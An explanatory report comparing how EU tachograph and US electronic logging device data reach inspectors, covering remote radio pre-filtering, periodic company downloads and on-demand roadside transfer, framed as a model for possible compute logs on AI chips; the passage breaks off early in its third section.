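# Remote and Physical Retrieval of Data from Mandated Vehicle Recorders, and What It Teaches for AI Chips

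## What vehicle recorders are for and how data leaves them

Most heavy goods vehicles and coaches in the European Union (EU) must have a tachograph, a device that logs how long the driver spends at the wheel. Most long-distance trucks and buses in the United States must have its counterpart, the electronic logging device (ELD). Inspectors use the logs to check that drivers keep to legal limits on driving and rest. Lawmakers have tried several ways of getting the data to inspectors: reading a few items by radio as the vehicle passes, having the haulage company download everything at fixed intervals, and having the driver transfer the log when an inspector asks. Some proposals would have AI chips keep a comparable log of how much computation they do. No law requires this yet, and anyone drafting one would also have to choose how inspectors get the data.

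### The limits behind the logs

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) has the stated aims of making competition in inland transport more equal, improving working conditions and making roads safer. Drivers may drive up to nine hours a day (ten on two days of the week), 56 hours a week and 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks. They must take 45 minutes of breaks for every four and a half hours of driving, either all at once or as 15 minutes followed later by 30. The rules apply to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and to vehicles built to carry more than nine people. Since 1 July 2026 they also apply to vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders or within a foreign country, according to the European Labour Authority (ELA) in *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*.

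The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which also runs the ELD rule, sets the US limits on driving hours. According to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a truck driver may drive for 11 hours after ten consecutive hours off duty, and only within the 14 hours after coming on duty. After eight hours of driving, the driver must take a 30-minute break. A driver who has been on duty for 60 hours in seven days, or 70 in eight, may not drive until the total falls or the driver has taken 34 hours off. Bus drivers may drive for ten hours after eight hours off duty, and may not drive after 15 hours on duty.

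Some of these limits run over a week or more, so a recorder's log of a single day's driving cannot show whether the driver has obeyed them. EU legislators acknowledged in the preamble to the 2006 regulation that nobody could enforce the two-week limit unless roadside checks covered the whole two weeks. The law also covers work other than driving. On-duty time includes loading and unloading, as the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* explains, and a device that senses movement cannot tell a driver who is unloading from one who is asleep. So in both systems the recorder logs driving automatically and the driver enters most of the rest by hand. This is why the US rule that made ELDs compulsory, FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), still requires companies to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's day, such as bills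 of lading and expense receipts.

### The parts of a tachograph and of an ELD

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), which sets the technical requirements for tachographs, describes the device as cables, a motion sensor and a vehicle unit. The motion sensor connects to the gearbox and produces a signal that represents speed or distance. Approved workshops seal that connection because anyone who could alter the signal there could falsify the device's records. The vehicle unit sits in the cab and contains a processor, a memory, a clock, a display, a printer and two card slots, one for the driver and one for a co-driver.

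The driver inserts a driver card, a personal smart card from their national authority, into the slot. Each driver may hold only one valid card. The tachograph writes the driver's activities both to its own memory and to the card. Drivers carry their own copy because the limits apply to people, and a driver may use several trucks in a week. According to *About tachograph equipment*, by Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA), the card holds 28 days of data before old entries begin to disappear, and the vehicle unit holds 365 days. Operators (the companies that run the vehicles), workshops and inspectors have their own types of card, each of which opens different functions. An inspector's control card gives access to the data in the vehicle unit and on driver cards. A company card gives access to the vehicle unit data that the company has locked as its own.

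The smart tachograph, required in newly registered vehicles since June 2019, adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio. It stores the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. Version 2, which followed in August 2023, also stores the vehicle's position when it crosses a border and when it is loaded or unloaded. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the main law on tachographs, forbids the permanent storage of any other positions.

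An ELD normally reads the engine's electronic control module, through a plug or over Bluetooth, so it doesn't need a separate motion sensor on the gearbox. The module supplies whether the engine is on, whether the vehicle is moving, the miles driven and the hours the engine has run. FMCSA's *FAQ* rules out satellite positioning as a substitute for that connection. The rest of the hardware can be a smartphone with a registered app, if the driver mounts it in a fixed position within view. The device must switch to "driving" by the time the vehicle reaches five miles per hour. After the vehicle has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to confirm or change the entry, and it switches to "on duty, not driving" if the driver doesn't answer within a minute. While the vehicle is moving, the device logs its position at least once an hour, to within about a mile. Every ELD also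 needs a display or a printer, so that an inspector can read the log even when electronic transfer fails.

An ELD may use a server belonging to its supplier or to the operator. FMCSA counts this central system as part of the ELD if a company uses it to manage or store the records, so the legal "device" can include equipment in a data centre as well as in the vehicle. FMCSA warns manufacturers that a unit that depends on a mobile connection may be unable to record or display the log where there is no coverage. A tachograph's original record, by contrast, stays in the vehicle unit and on the driver card, and a company's servers receive only downloaded copies.

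### From paper to files

Both devices replaced paper records. According to the RSA, the EU introduced analogue tachographs in 1985. In the disc type, a clock mechanism turned a paper chart by at least seven millimetres an hour while styluses traced speed, distance and working time on it. Drivers wrote their names, the registration number, the places where the day began and ended and the odometer readings on the chart by hand. Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in May 2006. US drivers drew their hours on a paper grid. A 1988 rule set standards for automatic recorders, which companies could use instead of paper, and a 2010 rule would have required companies with serious violations to use electronic recorders. A federal appeals court struck down the 2010 rule in 2011 because FMCSA had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The present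 mandate dates from December 2015. FMCSA began to enforce it on 18 December 2017 and let companies keep recorders of the 1988 type for two more years. Some drivers still use paper. The mandate exempts vehicles from before model year 2000 and drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30. When an ELD can no longer log hours accurately, its driver returns to paper until the operator has repaired or replaced it.

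An inspector who wanted to keep a paper chart had to take the original, and EU law still requires operators to give drivers enough spare sheets to replace any that officers take. With a digital file, someone can copy it without removing the original, send only part of it, or send it to a third party. Asking whether retrieval should be "remote or physical" therefore combines three separate questions: what channel carries the data, how much of the record is sent, and who holds the copy.

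### Channel

EU law defines downloading as copying some or all of the stored files, together with their digital signature, without altering or deleting the originals. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that lets the recipient check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The definition does not specify how the files are transferred, and the signature provides the same assurance whether they arrive over a mobile connection or on a USB stick. With either method, if someone has tampered with the motion sensor and the tachograph has not detected it, the file will contain false data under a valid signature.

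EU operators must download the data periodically, either by plugging in a reader at the depot or remotely. Ecofleet's *Tachograph* describes a fleet-tracking firm's service that collects the data while the vehicle is on the road. The firm can also host the card required for the download, so the whole process runs on a schedule without anyone touching the truck. Calling this retrieval "remote" is technically accurate but can mislead, because the file still goes to the operator, as it would by cable, and the inspector gets no closer to the data.

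The US labels mislead in the other direction. Manufacturers choose between "telematics" transfer (by web service and email) and "local" transfer (by USB and Bluetooth). Both normally happen at a roadside stop, with the inspector beside the truck and the driver starting the transfer, although "telematics" sounds like surveillance from a distance. FMCSA (2017) confirmed in a guidance note that the file may pass through the provider's own servers on the way, provided that an action at the roadside or in an investigation of the company triggers the transfer. "Local" transfer can also use the internet. During a Bluetooth transfer, the ELD uses the internet connection of the inspector's laptop to send the file to FMCSA's web service, and the inspector then retrieves it from there. The ELD rule does not require real-time tracking under either option.

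### Amount

The amount of data varies far more than the channels do. When a roadside reader contacts a moving truck by radio, EU law limits the exchange to twelve items, including the latest attempt to breach the device's security, any sensor fault and any driving without a valid card. At a US roadside stop, the ELD must be able to send the log for the current day and the previous seven, the eight days an inspector needs to apply the 70-hour limit. A safety official may also specify a longer period, up to the six months for which companies must keep their logs.

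European inspectors can look back further. A driver must produce the driver card on request, together with any printouts and handwritten records from the current day and the preceding 56, four times the fortnight over which the 90-hour limit applies. Officers also carry tools for downloading data from the vehicle unit. These records can prove more than the twelve warning items can. The items may give an officer good reason to suspect a truck, and since a change to the law in 2020 one of them can be a flag for excessive driving time, but they do not include the day-by-day log the officer would need to work out a fortnight's driving.

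### Custody

How the data leaves the recorder makes little difference to who keeps the copy. EU operators keep the downloaded files for at least a year, according to the European Union's *Employing road transport workers*, and hand them over when an authorised officer asks. US operators keep theirs for six months, with a back-up on a separate device. In both cases, the company under inspection stores the evidence until someone asks for it. The digital signature on an EU file would reveal a later alteration, but it cannot recover a file that the company has lost or never downloaded.

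When data go straight to the authorities, the worry is instead how long the state may keep them. EU rules require officers to delete data read from a tachograph by radio within three hours, unless the data indicate possible manipulation or misuse of the device.

### Three positions on retrieval

Answering these questions separately makes it possible to combine methods. EU law combines radio readings, periodic downloads and roadside inspection of the full record, while US law relies chiefly on transfer at the inspector's request. There are still three competing positions on which method to rely on most.

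A remote radio reading should only help officers decide which truck to stop. Any penalty has to be based on what they find when they inspect the truck.

Another approach relies mainly on full downloads at fixed intervals, which in the EU means at least every 28 days for driver cards and every 90 days for vehicle units. The operator keeps the files, so inspectors can examine months of driving at the company's premises even if they never stopped the truck on the road.

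The last would give inspectors the full record on demand, as happens when a US driver sends an ELD file during a stop. The authorities need not receive any data before an official asks. The official then receives the log itself, covering every day that counts toward the weekly limits.

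## The first position: a remote signal should only choose which vehicles to stop

Stopping a truck takes the officer's and the driver's time, even when the inspection finds nothing. The EU legislator's case for reading tachographs by radio is that officers who saw a few warning signs before choosing a truck could spend more of their time on vehicles whose tachographs have recorded something odd, and let more of the others drive on. Article 9 of the EU's tachograph regulation, headed "Remote early detection of possible manipulation or misuse", gives the purpose as making targeted roadside checks easier. The European Commission specifies the radio link in Appendix 14 of its technical requirements, and describes the function there as a "pre-filter" that does not replace formal inspection.

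The case also depends on the difference between a warning sign and proof. The regulation defines an "event" as an abnormal operation that may result from attempted fraud, and a "fault" as one that may result from a malfunction. The radio data include both, and even an event can have an innocent cause. A gap in the power supply could mean that someone unplugged the tachograph to hide a night's driving, or that a mechanic changed the battery. An officer has to examine the truck to find out which.

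During the examination, trained officers may remove the seal between the motion sensor and the gearbox to look for a device that alters the signal. Neither a radio reading nor a download can reveal such a device if the tachograph has failed to detect it. An officer who removes the seal must keep their control card in the tachograph until the inspection ends and issue a written statement with the time and the numbers of the old seal and any new one.

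### One reading, step by step

The vehicle unit prepares the warning data before the truck comes near an officer. While the ignition is on, it updates the data every 60 seconds, adds the time, encrypts the result and passes it to a radio module, where it replaces the previous set. The module can sit inside the vehicle unit, with the antenna on the windscreen, or somewhere between the two. A cable or Bluetooth link connects it to the vehicle unit. The module keeps the latest set in memory after the driver switches off the ignition, so the data remain available when the truck is parked.

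Under the workflow the European Commission set in 2016, the officer first inserts a control card into the reader. The card lets the reader start the exchange and decrypt the reply. The officer then aims the reader at the centre of the truck's windscreen. Officers can hold the reader, set it on a tripod at the roadside, or use it from a moving car, for instance while driving directly ahead of the truck.

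The radio exchange itself runs as follows:

1. The reader broadcasts a beacon that lists the services it supports. If the list does not include the one for freight vehicles, the truck's module does not reply.
2. The module asks for a private time slot in which to transmit, and the reader grants one.
3. The module sends a list of the applications it offers. If tachograph monitoring is not among them, the reader ends the session.
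4. The reader requests the tachograph data and grants another slot.
5. The module sends the encrypted data, together with the security data that the reader needs to decrypt and check them.
6. The reader confirms receipt and closes the session. If the data did not arrive properly, it repeats the request.

After that, the module will not reconnect to the same reader until it has been out of range for 255 seconds or the reader has changed its identifier. Toll systems use the same 5.8 GHz band, so officers should not use a reader within 200 metres of a working gantry.

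Once the reader has decrypted the data, it gives the result on a screen, on paper or as a sound. The officer then decides whether to stop the truck, or asks a colleague to stop it. A truck travelling at 90 km/h reaches a colleague one kilometre down the road in 40 seconds, so the officer has little time to decide. The data may also be up to a minute old, and a truck at that speed covers 1.5 kilometres in a minute.

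The link can carry more than tachograph data. If a truck has its own weighing system, the European Commission requires the same facility to transmit the weight, so that officers can look for overloaded vehicles. The Commission also specified that the equipment must be able to collect other kinds of data.

### What the reader receives

A version 1 smart tachograph covers eleven of the twelve kinds of data in Article 9, omitting the driving-time warning that EU lawmakers added in 2020. The vehicle unit turns these eleven kinds into 19 items. The definitions below are the European Commission's, from the text in force at the end of 2020.

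| Kind of data | Items | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Registration plate | Text |
| Warnings from the last ten days | Speeding; driving without a valid card; inserting a card while driving; motion data error; vehicle motion conflict | Yes or no |
| Cards and activity | No valid driver card present; second driver card present; current activity other than driving; last card session not properly closed | Yes or no |
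| Interruptions and faults | Longest power interruption; faults in the motion sensor or satellite receiver | Number |
| Dates and times | Last clock adjustment; last attempted security breach; last calibration; previous calibration; first installation; last update of the data | Date and time |
| Speed | Speed at the last update | Number |

A "motion data error" warning means that data from the motion sensor has stopped arriving or failed a security check. A "vehicle motion conflict" warning means that data from another source, such as the satellite receiver, contradicts the sensor's data on whether or how the vehicle is moving.

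The yes/no warnings give little detail. A "yes" for speeding means that the tachograph recorded at least one speeding event, but doesn't show how many there were, when they happened or how fast the truck was going. A driver who went slightly too fast once last week produces the same flag as one who speeds every day. The ten-day memory does have an advantage over a live reading, because a driver who sees the officers ahead and quickly inserts the right card cannot clear the flag for having driven without one.

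How long that memory lasts is less clear. For most of the warnings, the Commission writes "the last 10 days of occurrence". The same regulation's rules on storing events use almost the same phrase to mean the ten most recent days on which an event of that type happened, which may be spread over months. If the phrase means the same thing for the flags, an old event could keep a flag on for much longer than ten calendar days. For a vehicle motion conflict, the instruction refers simply to the last ten days.

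The power supply item is also ambiguous. The vehicle unit must send the longest interruption, but the description beside that instruction refers to the number of interruptions. An officer would need to respond differently to one six-hour interruption than to six one-minute ones. The sensor item is better defined, as a code from 0 to 7 that covers every combination of three problems: a faulty motion sensor, a faulty satellite receiver and a failed connection to an external receiver.

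Some items become more useful when an officer compares them with what is happening on the road. If someone has used a magnet to suppress the motion sensor's signal, the tachograph's speed and activity items may show a stationary truck and a resting driver while the officer watches the truck go by at 80 km/h. The officer would still have to check how old the reading was, because a truck that left a lay-by half a minute ago could show a speed of zero without any tampering.

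No heading in Article 9 covers the items on a second driver's card, the current activity or an improperly closed card session. The article requires only that the data "relate to" the listed events, and the Commission evidently read this as allowing some contextual data. The additions are small, but they show that the technical specification can widen a list that looks closed in the legislation.

Version 2 adds six items, for a total of 25. Five concern driving time: the current continuous stretch, the longest daily totals for recent shifts and for the current week, and the totals for the week and the fortnight. The sixth gives the time of the latest satellite position that the tachograph could authenticate. With the driving totals, an officer can use the pre-filter to look for tired drivers as well as suspect equipment. But the officer cannot tell from totals alone whether, for example, someone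 recorded a period of driving under another driver's card.

### What officers may do with a reading

The tachograph communicates only when an authority's equipment requests it. The authorities that enforce the EU's road transport rules can access the data, as can workshops that need to check whether the tachograph works. Authorities may share the data only with bodies that check driving and rest times, and with courts in an ongoing case. Haulage companies must tell their drivers that the tachograph can be read remotely.

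The European Commission also ruled out sending the driver's identity over the radio link, which gives drivers some privacy. The data still includes the registration plate, and the company will normally know who was driving the truck that day, but the officer holding the reader has to stop the truck or contact the company to get a name.

Article 9 lets authorities store the data only for as long as the roadside check lasts, and for no more than three hours. If the data indicate possible manipulation or misuse, the officer may keep them beyond three hours and inspect the truck, but must delete them if the inspection does not confirm the suspicion.

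As a result, an authority cannot build up a history of the trucks that pass its readers. The rule protects law-abiding drivers and companies, but it also makes enforcement harder, because an officer cannot compare today's reading with last month's to see whether a truck's power supply fails every Friday night. The rule also makes the pre-filter harder to evaluate. Any offenders it missed would be among the trucks that produced a normal reading, and authorities will have few records of those trucks unless they keep anonymous counts.

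The 2020 change created a further difficulty. Authorities may use the data only to verify compliance with the tachograph regulation, but the driving limits are in the separate 2006 regulation. The exception to the three-hour rule does not seem to apply either, because driving for too long is not in itself manipulation or misuse of a tachograph. Lawmakers presumably put driving time on the list so that officers would act on it. On a literal reading, though, officers who see an excessive total may stop the truck but must then delete the reading and establish the offence from the driver card and the vehicle unit.

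The ban on automatic penalties is even stricter. A remote reading may "in no case" lead to an automatic fine or penalty for the driver or the company. Unlike a speed camera in many countries, a tachograph reader cannot trigger a fine without an officer meeting the driver, even if the data show an attempted security breach an hour earlier. The authority may use the data to decide whether to inspect the truck.

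A normal reading does not exempt a truck from inspection either. Officers may still carry out random checks under the EU's risk rating system, in which national authorities rate companies by their past offences. If a normal reading did exempt trucks, a company that had found a form of tampering the tachograph could not detect would get a normal reading every time and could rely on its trucks never being inspected.

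The law does not specify which readings justify a stop, and the European Commission left the criteria to equipment designers and each authority's policy. One authority could stop every truck with any warning, while another could wait for a security breach combined with a sensor fault. Both would be using the data lawfully, but the second would stop far fewer honest drivers and miss more offenders. Measurements of how well remote screening finds cheats therefore depend partly on the policy of the authority doing the screening.

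### When a truck does not reply

A driver who expects a bad reading has a reason to block the signal. The European Commission therefore made it an offence to disconnect the antenna or interfere with it, whatever the tachograph would have shown. Deliberately masking the antenna is also an offence. If a cable connects the antenna to the radio module, its construction must make illegal disconnection difficult.

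An officer may also get no reply because an object is accidentally blocking the antenna's signal. The 2016 version of the rules said that no metal objects should be in front of the antenna or close to it, and gave name badges, stickers, sun visors and a windscreen wiper at rest as examples.

Disconnecting the radio module leaves a trace in the vehicle unit. The unit sends new data to the module every minute and records an event if the module does not acknowledge the data or reports more than three failures. This event is not among the 19 items, and a disconnected module could not transmit it anyway, so an officer can find it only after stopping the truck.

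Masking the antenna could be harder to trace. Foil over the antenna blocks the signal to the roadside but leaves the cable connection between the module and the vehicle unit intact. The module would go on acknowledging the data every minute, so nothing would trigger the vehicle unit to record an event. An officer would have to look at the windscreen or test the antenna to find the foil.

A missing reply is weak evidence as long as many trucks have no radio to reply with. First-generation digital tachographs lack one, and the Commission's rules let operators keep them for domestic transport until they wear out. Officers could narrow down which silent trucks to stop by checking their age, since every vehicle first registered since June 2019 that needs a tachograph should be able to reply. How much remote screening can achieve depends on the roll-out of readers and newer tachographs.

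### How much data a passing truck could send

Officers have to stop the truck to see the full record. A rough calculation shows to what extent the radio link would instead let the truck send that record as it drives past.

The European Commission specifies a workshop test in which the antenna must complete a reading at distances between two and ten metres, with a success rate above 99 per cent over 1,000 attempts. If those distances mark the reading zone, the zone is eight metres long, and a truck at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) crosses it in 0.32 seconds. The module sends data at 250 kilobits per second, so it can send at most 80 kilobits, or about 10 kilobytes, in that time.

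The size of a full vehicle-unit download varies with the number of days it covers and what happened on them, but the speed data alone is too large to send while the truck crosses the zone. The vehicle unit has to store the truck's speed for every second of at least the last 24 hours of driving. At one byte per second, this comes to 86,400 bytes, more than eight times what the truck could send in the zone. Sending it would take about 2.8 seconds, during which the truck would travel 69 metres. The download also contains months of records of driver activities, card insertions, events and faults.

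The real reading zone may be longer or shorter than eight metres, because conditions on a motorway differ from those in a workshop. The Commission's revised text requires installers to position the antenna for a reader 15 metres in front of the truck and two metres above the ground. If the zone ran from two metres to 15, the truck would have 0.52 seconds and could send about 16 kilobytes, still less than a fifth of the speed data.

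By contrast, the warning data need very little of this capacity. The 19 items take up roughly 50 bytes before encryption, judging by a count of the fields. The Commission's basic test of the link sends 100 bytes, and an encrypted reading is probably about that size. If so, the example messages in Appendix 14 add up to about six milliseconds of transmission for the whole exchange, plus up to five for the module to wake up. The truck moves less than 30 centimetres in that time. Pauses between messages would lengthen the exchange, but there is ample time to repeat a failed request.

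So a truck passing a roadside reader could send about a hundred times as much as it does, but far less than the full record. That limit assumes a stationary reader. If officers read the truck from a car moving only 5 km/h faster or slower, the truck stays within the eight-metre zone for nearly six seconds and could send about 180 kilobytes, twice the day's speed data. At matching speeds, the zone would impose no time limit. The present radio module holds only the warning data, so sending more would require different equipment, but the speed of the link would not prevent it. The list is short because Article 9 allows only the data officers need to choose which trucks to stop.

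## The second position: the full record should be downloaded at fixed intervals

A truck is within range of a roadside reader for only a fraction of a second, which is too short to send its full record. The company that runs the truck has time to copy the full record, either overnight at the depot or over a mobile network while the truck is working, and EU law requires it to do so at fixed intervals. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010) explains in its preamble that authorities need regular downloads to check effectively whether drivers and companies obey the limits on driving and rest.

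The one-page regulation requires companies to download data from each vehicle unit at least every 90 days and from each driver card at least every 28 days, "in such a way that no data is lost". This covers everything a digital tachograph records except detailed speed data. The European Union originally let each member state set the intervals, but the Commission wanted companies throughout the Union to work under the same conditions. The transport news site trans.info lists the same two intervals among the duties of companies whose vans came under the tachograph rules in 2026.

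### Why 28 and 90 days

When a tachograph's memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, so a company will lose data if it waits longer between downloads than the period the memory covers. The Commission does not explain its two numbers in the regulation, but the storage requirements largely account for them.

| Memory | Minimum capacity | Longest interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver card, 2016 specification | 28 days | 28 days | None |
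| Driver card, current | 56 days | 28 days | 28 days |
| Vehicle unit, driver activities | 365 days | 90 days | 275 days |
| Vehicle unit, detailed speed | 24 hours of driving | No duty to download | – |

The margin is the time a company has to repeat a failed download before the oldest entries disappear. With the 2016 card it has none, and the 28 days are themselves an estimate. The European Commission assumed that a driver changes activity, for instance from driving to rest, 93 times a day, or 2,604 times in 28 days. A delivery driver who averaged 130 changes a day would fill the same space in 20 days. A company that waited the full 28 days could lose the first eight days' entries, so the "no data is lost" clause requires it to download sooner.

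Current cards store at least 56 days of data, according to the European Commission. Storage was extended for roadside inspections, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020) calls it essential that officers can check the preceding 56 days. The European Commission's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023) confirms that the download interval stayed at 28 days when the roadside period doubled, so companies with newer cards have four more weeks to repeat a failed download.

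Some drivers still carry cards that cannot hold 56 days of records. *EU clarifies tachograph checks* (trans.info) reports, from a Commission question-and-answer document, that these drivers can carry printouts or receive the company's downloaded copy electronically. The company's archive can therefore supply part of the evidence for a roadside inspection.

The vehicle unit has much more room than the driver card. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016) counts 365 days of its data as 93,440 activity changes, or 256 a day. A truck would have to average more than 1,038 a day to overwrite any of them within 90 days. The difference goes back to Regulation (EC) No 2135/98, which introduced driver cards. Its preamble called for a record of the driver's work over "the last few days" and of the vehicle's over several months.

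The vehicle unit stores fewer events than activities. It has to keep only the ten most recent attempted security breaches of each type. If someone attempted the same type of breach on a truck once a week, about 13 attempts would occur between downloads 90 days apart, and the first three could be lost. Read literally, the no-loss clause requires more frequent downloads from that truck, but the company may not know about the attempts until it downloads the data.

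Detailed speed data would need the shortest interval. A driver who drives nine hours a day fills the 24-hour speed memory in less than three days, and two drivers sharing the truck fill it faster. To keep every second of speed data, companies would have to download it from each truck about every two days. The Commission said it limited the data to reduce the administrative burden.

A download that leaves out the speed data can miss signs of tampering. The European Union's *Directive 2006/22/EC* (2006), which sets minimum standards for enforcement, requires officers to have software that produces a detailed speed profile before they inspect a vehicle's recording equipment. A loaded truck cannot brake from 80 km/h to a standstill in one second, so a profile showing such a stop suggests that someone interrupted the sensor signal. Officers usually have to take this evidence from the truck within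 a few days.

### How the UK wrote the duty

A rule that no data may be lost leaves open what a company should do when it sells a truck or when a vehicle unit starts to fail. Section 97D of the UK's Transport Act 1968, *Vehicle units*, covers such cases. It places the duty on a company that controls the vehicle's use, meaning that the company can decide who drives it, when and for what purpose.

The 90-day period normally starts on the day after the last download. If the company does not use the vehicle during that period, a new one starts on the first day it uses the vehicle again. For example, if a company downloads the data on 1 March and parks the truck until 1 July, the next download is due by 28 September.

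The company must also download the data, whatever the date:

- immediately before it transfers control of the vehicle to someone else;
- without delay when it permanently removes the vehicle unit from service in the vehicle;
- without delay when it learns that the unit is malfunctioning, unless the fault makes a download impossible;
- without delay when it could reasonably foresee that the unit is about to erase data in normal operation.

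The last of these makes compliance with the EU's no-loss clause depend on what the company should have expected. A haulier whose drivers change activity unusually often could not defend a gap in the records by saying that 90 days had not yet passed.

The UK text is stricter than the EU regulation in one respect, because Section 97D counts every day once the period has started. According to the regulation's preamble, only days with recorded activity should count towards the maximum periods. A truck that works five days a week would take 18 weeks, or 126 calendar days, to reach 90 days of recorded activity.

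### How a download works

The RSA tells Irish hauliers that the company needs a company card and a download device, which can be an ordinary computer. An employee inserts the card into the vehicle unit, connects the device to the unit's download socket and selects the data. The device then sends requests and the vehicle unit responds, under the protocol in Appendix 7 of the European Commission's technical requirements.

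The device first requests an overview, which identifies the vehicle, gives the earliest and latest dates of the available data, and lists previous inspections and the periods that companies have locked as their own. The overview also gives the date of the last company download, so an inspector can see whether the company is late.

The device then requests driver activities one calendar day at a time, so a 90-day download takes up to 90 requests. Each reply includes changes of activity, card insertions and withdrawals, the places where work began or ended, and the odometer reading at the end of the day. A smart tachograph adds its three-hourly positions. Further requests retrieve events, faults and technical data such as calibrations. The device can also request detailed speed data, although the company need not collect it.

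The vehicle unit splits long replies into pieces of up to 255 bytes, and the device acknowledges each piece before the unit sends the next. If a reply does not arrive, the device can send its request up to three times in all. The fastest setting listed for the cable is 115,200 bits per second, less than half the speed of the roadside radio link. At that rate, a day of second-by-second speed data would take at least six seconds to copy, which would be too slow for a truck passing a reader but makes no difference to one parked at a depot.

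An employee can read a driver card through the vehicle unit or in a separate card reader. The company needs data from both the card and the vehicle unit, because each records activities that the other lacks. Under the 2016 specification, the vehicle unit does not store activities that a driver enters by hand, such as loading done before inserting the card. The card stores those, along with the driver's work in other trucks. But if a driver takes the card out and drives on, only the vehicle unit records the driving. By comparing the two, an inspector can find driving with no card inserted on an evening when the driver's card shows no work.

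### What the signature proves

Before exporting a block of data, the vehicle unit computes a short digest of it and signs the digest with a secret key. *Appendix 11* of the Commission's technical requirements sets out the cryptography. The inspector's software recomputes the digest from the file and checks it against the signature. If someone at the company has changed eleven hours of driving to nine, the two no longer match, and the company cannot make a new signature without the secret key.

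The check also depends on knowing whose key made the signature. The download includes a certificate for the vehicle unit and another for the member state that vouches for the unit. To verify these certificates, the inspector must have a trusted European public key obtained separately from the download. Otherwise a forger could invent a vehicle unit, sign false data with its key and supply matching certificates. The enforcement directive requires member states to give their officers the software for checking signatures.

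A failed check shows that the file differs from what the vehicle unit signed, but not what the original contained or whether the change was deliberate. The inspector can often settle that by downloading the same days again, because copying the data does not erase it and the vehicle unit keeps about a year of activities.

The vehicle unit signs each day's activities separately, so if a company removed a whole day from its archive, the signatures on the remaining days would still be valid. Odometer readings make such a gap visible. If the truck finished Monday at 400,000 km and a driver inserted a card on Wednesday at 400,600 km, the company has to account for the 600 km driven in between.

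Data that were false before the vehicle unit signed them are harder to catch. If a driver blocks the motion sensor with a magnet for two hours and the tachograph does not detect it, the signature is valid and the odometer readings match the false log, because they omit the same distance. If a driver borrows a colleague's card, the signature is also valid, and the driving times are correct but recorded under the wrong name. The directive therefore tells officers to look, where appropriate, for devices that alter data "prior to encryption", which means examining the truck as well as the file.

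### Downloading over a mobile network

The vehicle unit may also send its data by another route to a company that has authenticated itself over the same connection. The European Commission made this feature optional and allowed it in any mode of operation, so the truck does not have to return to the depot. The company card can stay in a reader at the office, and the company gets the same access as if an employee had inserted the card in the cab.

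When downloads are remote, more frequent ones take little extra labour. *Download cockpit*, a help page by de Vries for one fleet-management service, describes a default interval of seven days, which customers can shorten to one. The service marks a vehicle yellow if a download fails within the customer's chosen interval and red if it fails within the required one. A company that downloads weekly and misses once still has most of the 90 days left to try again.

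A shorter interval between downloads helps the company's managers more than it helps inspectors. The managers can find out within days that a driver is skipping breaks, while the inspectors still see nothing until they ask for the files.

### Checks at the company's premises

Under the 2006 driving-time regulation, companies must keep downloaded data for a year after the tachograph recorded them. The RSA tells Irish companies to count the year from the download instead. A company that follows this advice keeps an entry that was 90 days old at download for 90 days longer than the regulation requires.

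If a company hands over data at the authorities' request and officers examine them in their own offices, the check has the same legal status as a visit to the company. Both kinds of check cover more than roadside checks do, including compliance with the two-week driving limit and the weekly rest rules. They are also the only checks in which officers may comprehensively assess compliance with the separate EU directive on drivers' total working time, which includes loading and other work.

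The European Union requires each state to check at least 3 per cent of the days that drivers work. Officers must check at least 30 per cent of those days at the roadside and at least half at companies' premises. A state that did only the minimum would check 1.5 per cent of all working days at premises. If its officers examined a full year of each driver's records, they could meet that minimum by checking one driver in 67.

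Officers choose which companies' premises to check based partly on past experience, and they must also check premises after finding serious infringements at the roadside. They check companies with a high risk rating more closely and more often. Serious infringements in one week of a driver's card data can therefore lead inspectors to examine a year of files for the whole fleet.

### Completeness, delay and custody

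The best argument for periodic downloads is that they preserve records from days when no officer was watching. A roadside reader collects a few warnings from passing trucks, while the downloaded records cover every truck and driver in enough detail to reconstruct two weeks of driving hour by hour. An inspector can check a driver's account of one night against the driver's card, the vehicle unit and the records of the next truck the driver used.

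The record also survives without a live connection, so a truck can spend a week beyond mobile coverage and send everything afterwards. The Commission requires the vehicle unit's memory to keep its data through a power cut of up to twelve months, so a truck that has stood disconnected for half a year should still have its record. A system that relied on continuous transmission would need another way to recover what it missed.

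However, the data may be old by the time anyone reads them. With downloads exactly 90 days apart, the average vehicle-unit entry is 45 days old when the company receives it. For driver cards the average is 14 days. Daily downloads remove most of that delay for the company, but the authorities still have to select the company and request the files. They can use the files to establish months later that a driver was dangerously tired, which is too late to take the driver off the road that night.

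The company under inspection also keeps the records, and it can fail to produce them. The directive ranks missing downloads as a "very serious" infringement, one level below its highest category, which includes driving for 15 hours in a day and deliberately concealing or destroying data. A company whose records show 15 hours of driving in a day would therefore face a less serious charge if it claimed to have lost the data and nobody could prove otherwise.

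The vehicle unit holds the original record, which limits what a company can gain by that. For about a year, inspectors who can find the truck can download the missing days from it. If the company has sold the truck abroad or scrapped the unit, its own copy may be the only one left. The company may delete that copy after 12 months, and in a state that checks only the legal minimum, inspectors will not have looked at 97 per cent of working days by then.

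## The third position: inspectors should get the full record on demand

A US driver must hand over the log during a stop, so the officer does not have to wait for a company to download anything. If the log shows too many hours, the officer can order the driver off the road at once. FMCSA set out how the handover works in the ELD rule of December 2015, and the current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An ELD must support either telematics transfer (both web service and email) or local transfer (both USB and Bluetooth).

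FMCSA (2022) explained in a guidance note that each device needs at least one complete option, so makers cannot combine part of one with part of the other. A device that offered only web services and USB would not comply. Makers may add other methods to a complete option.

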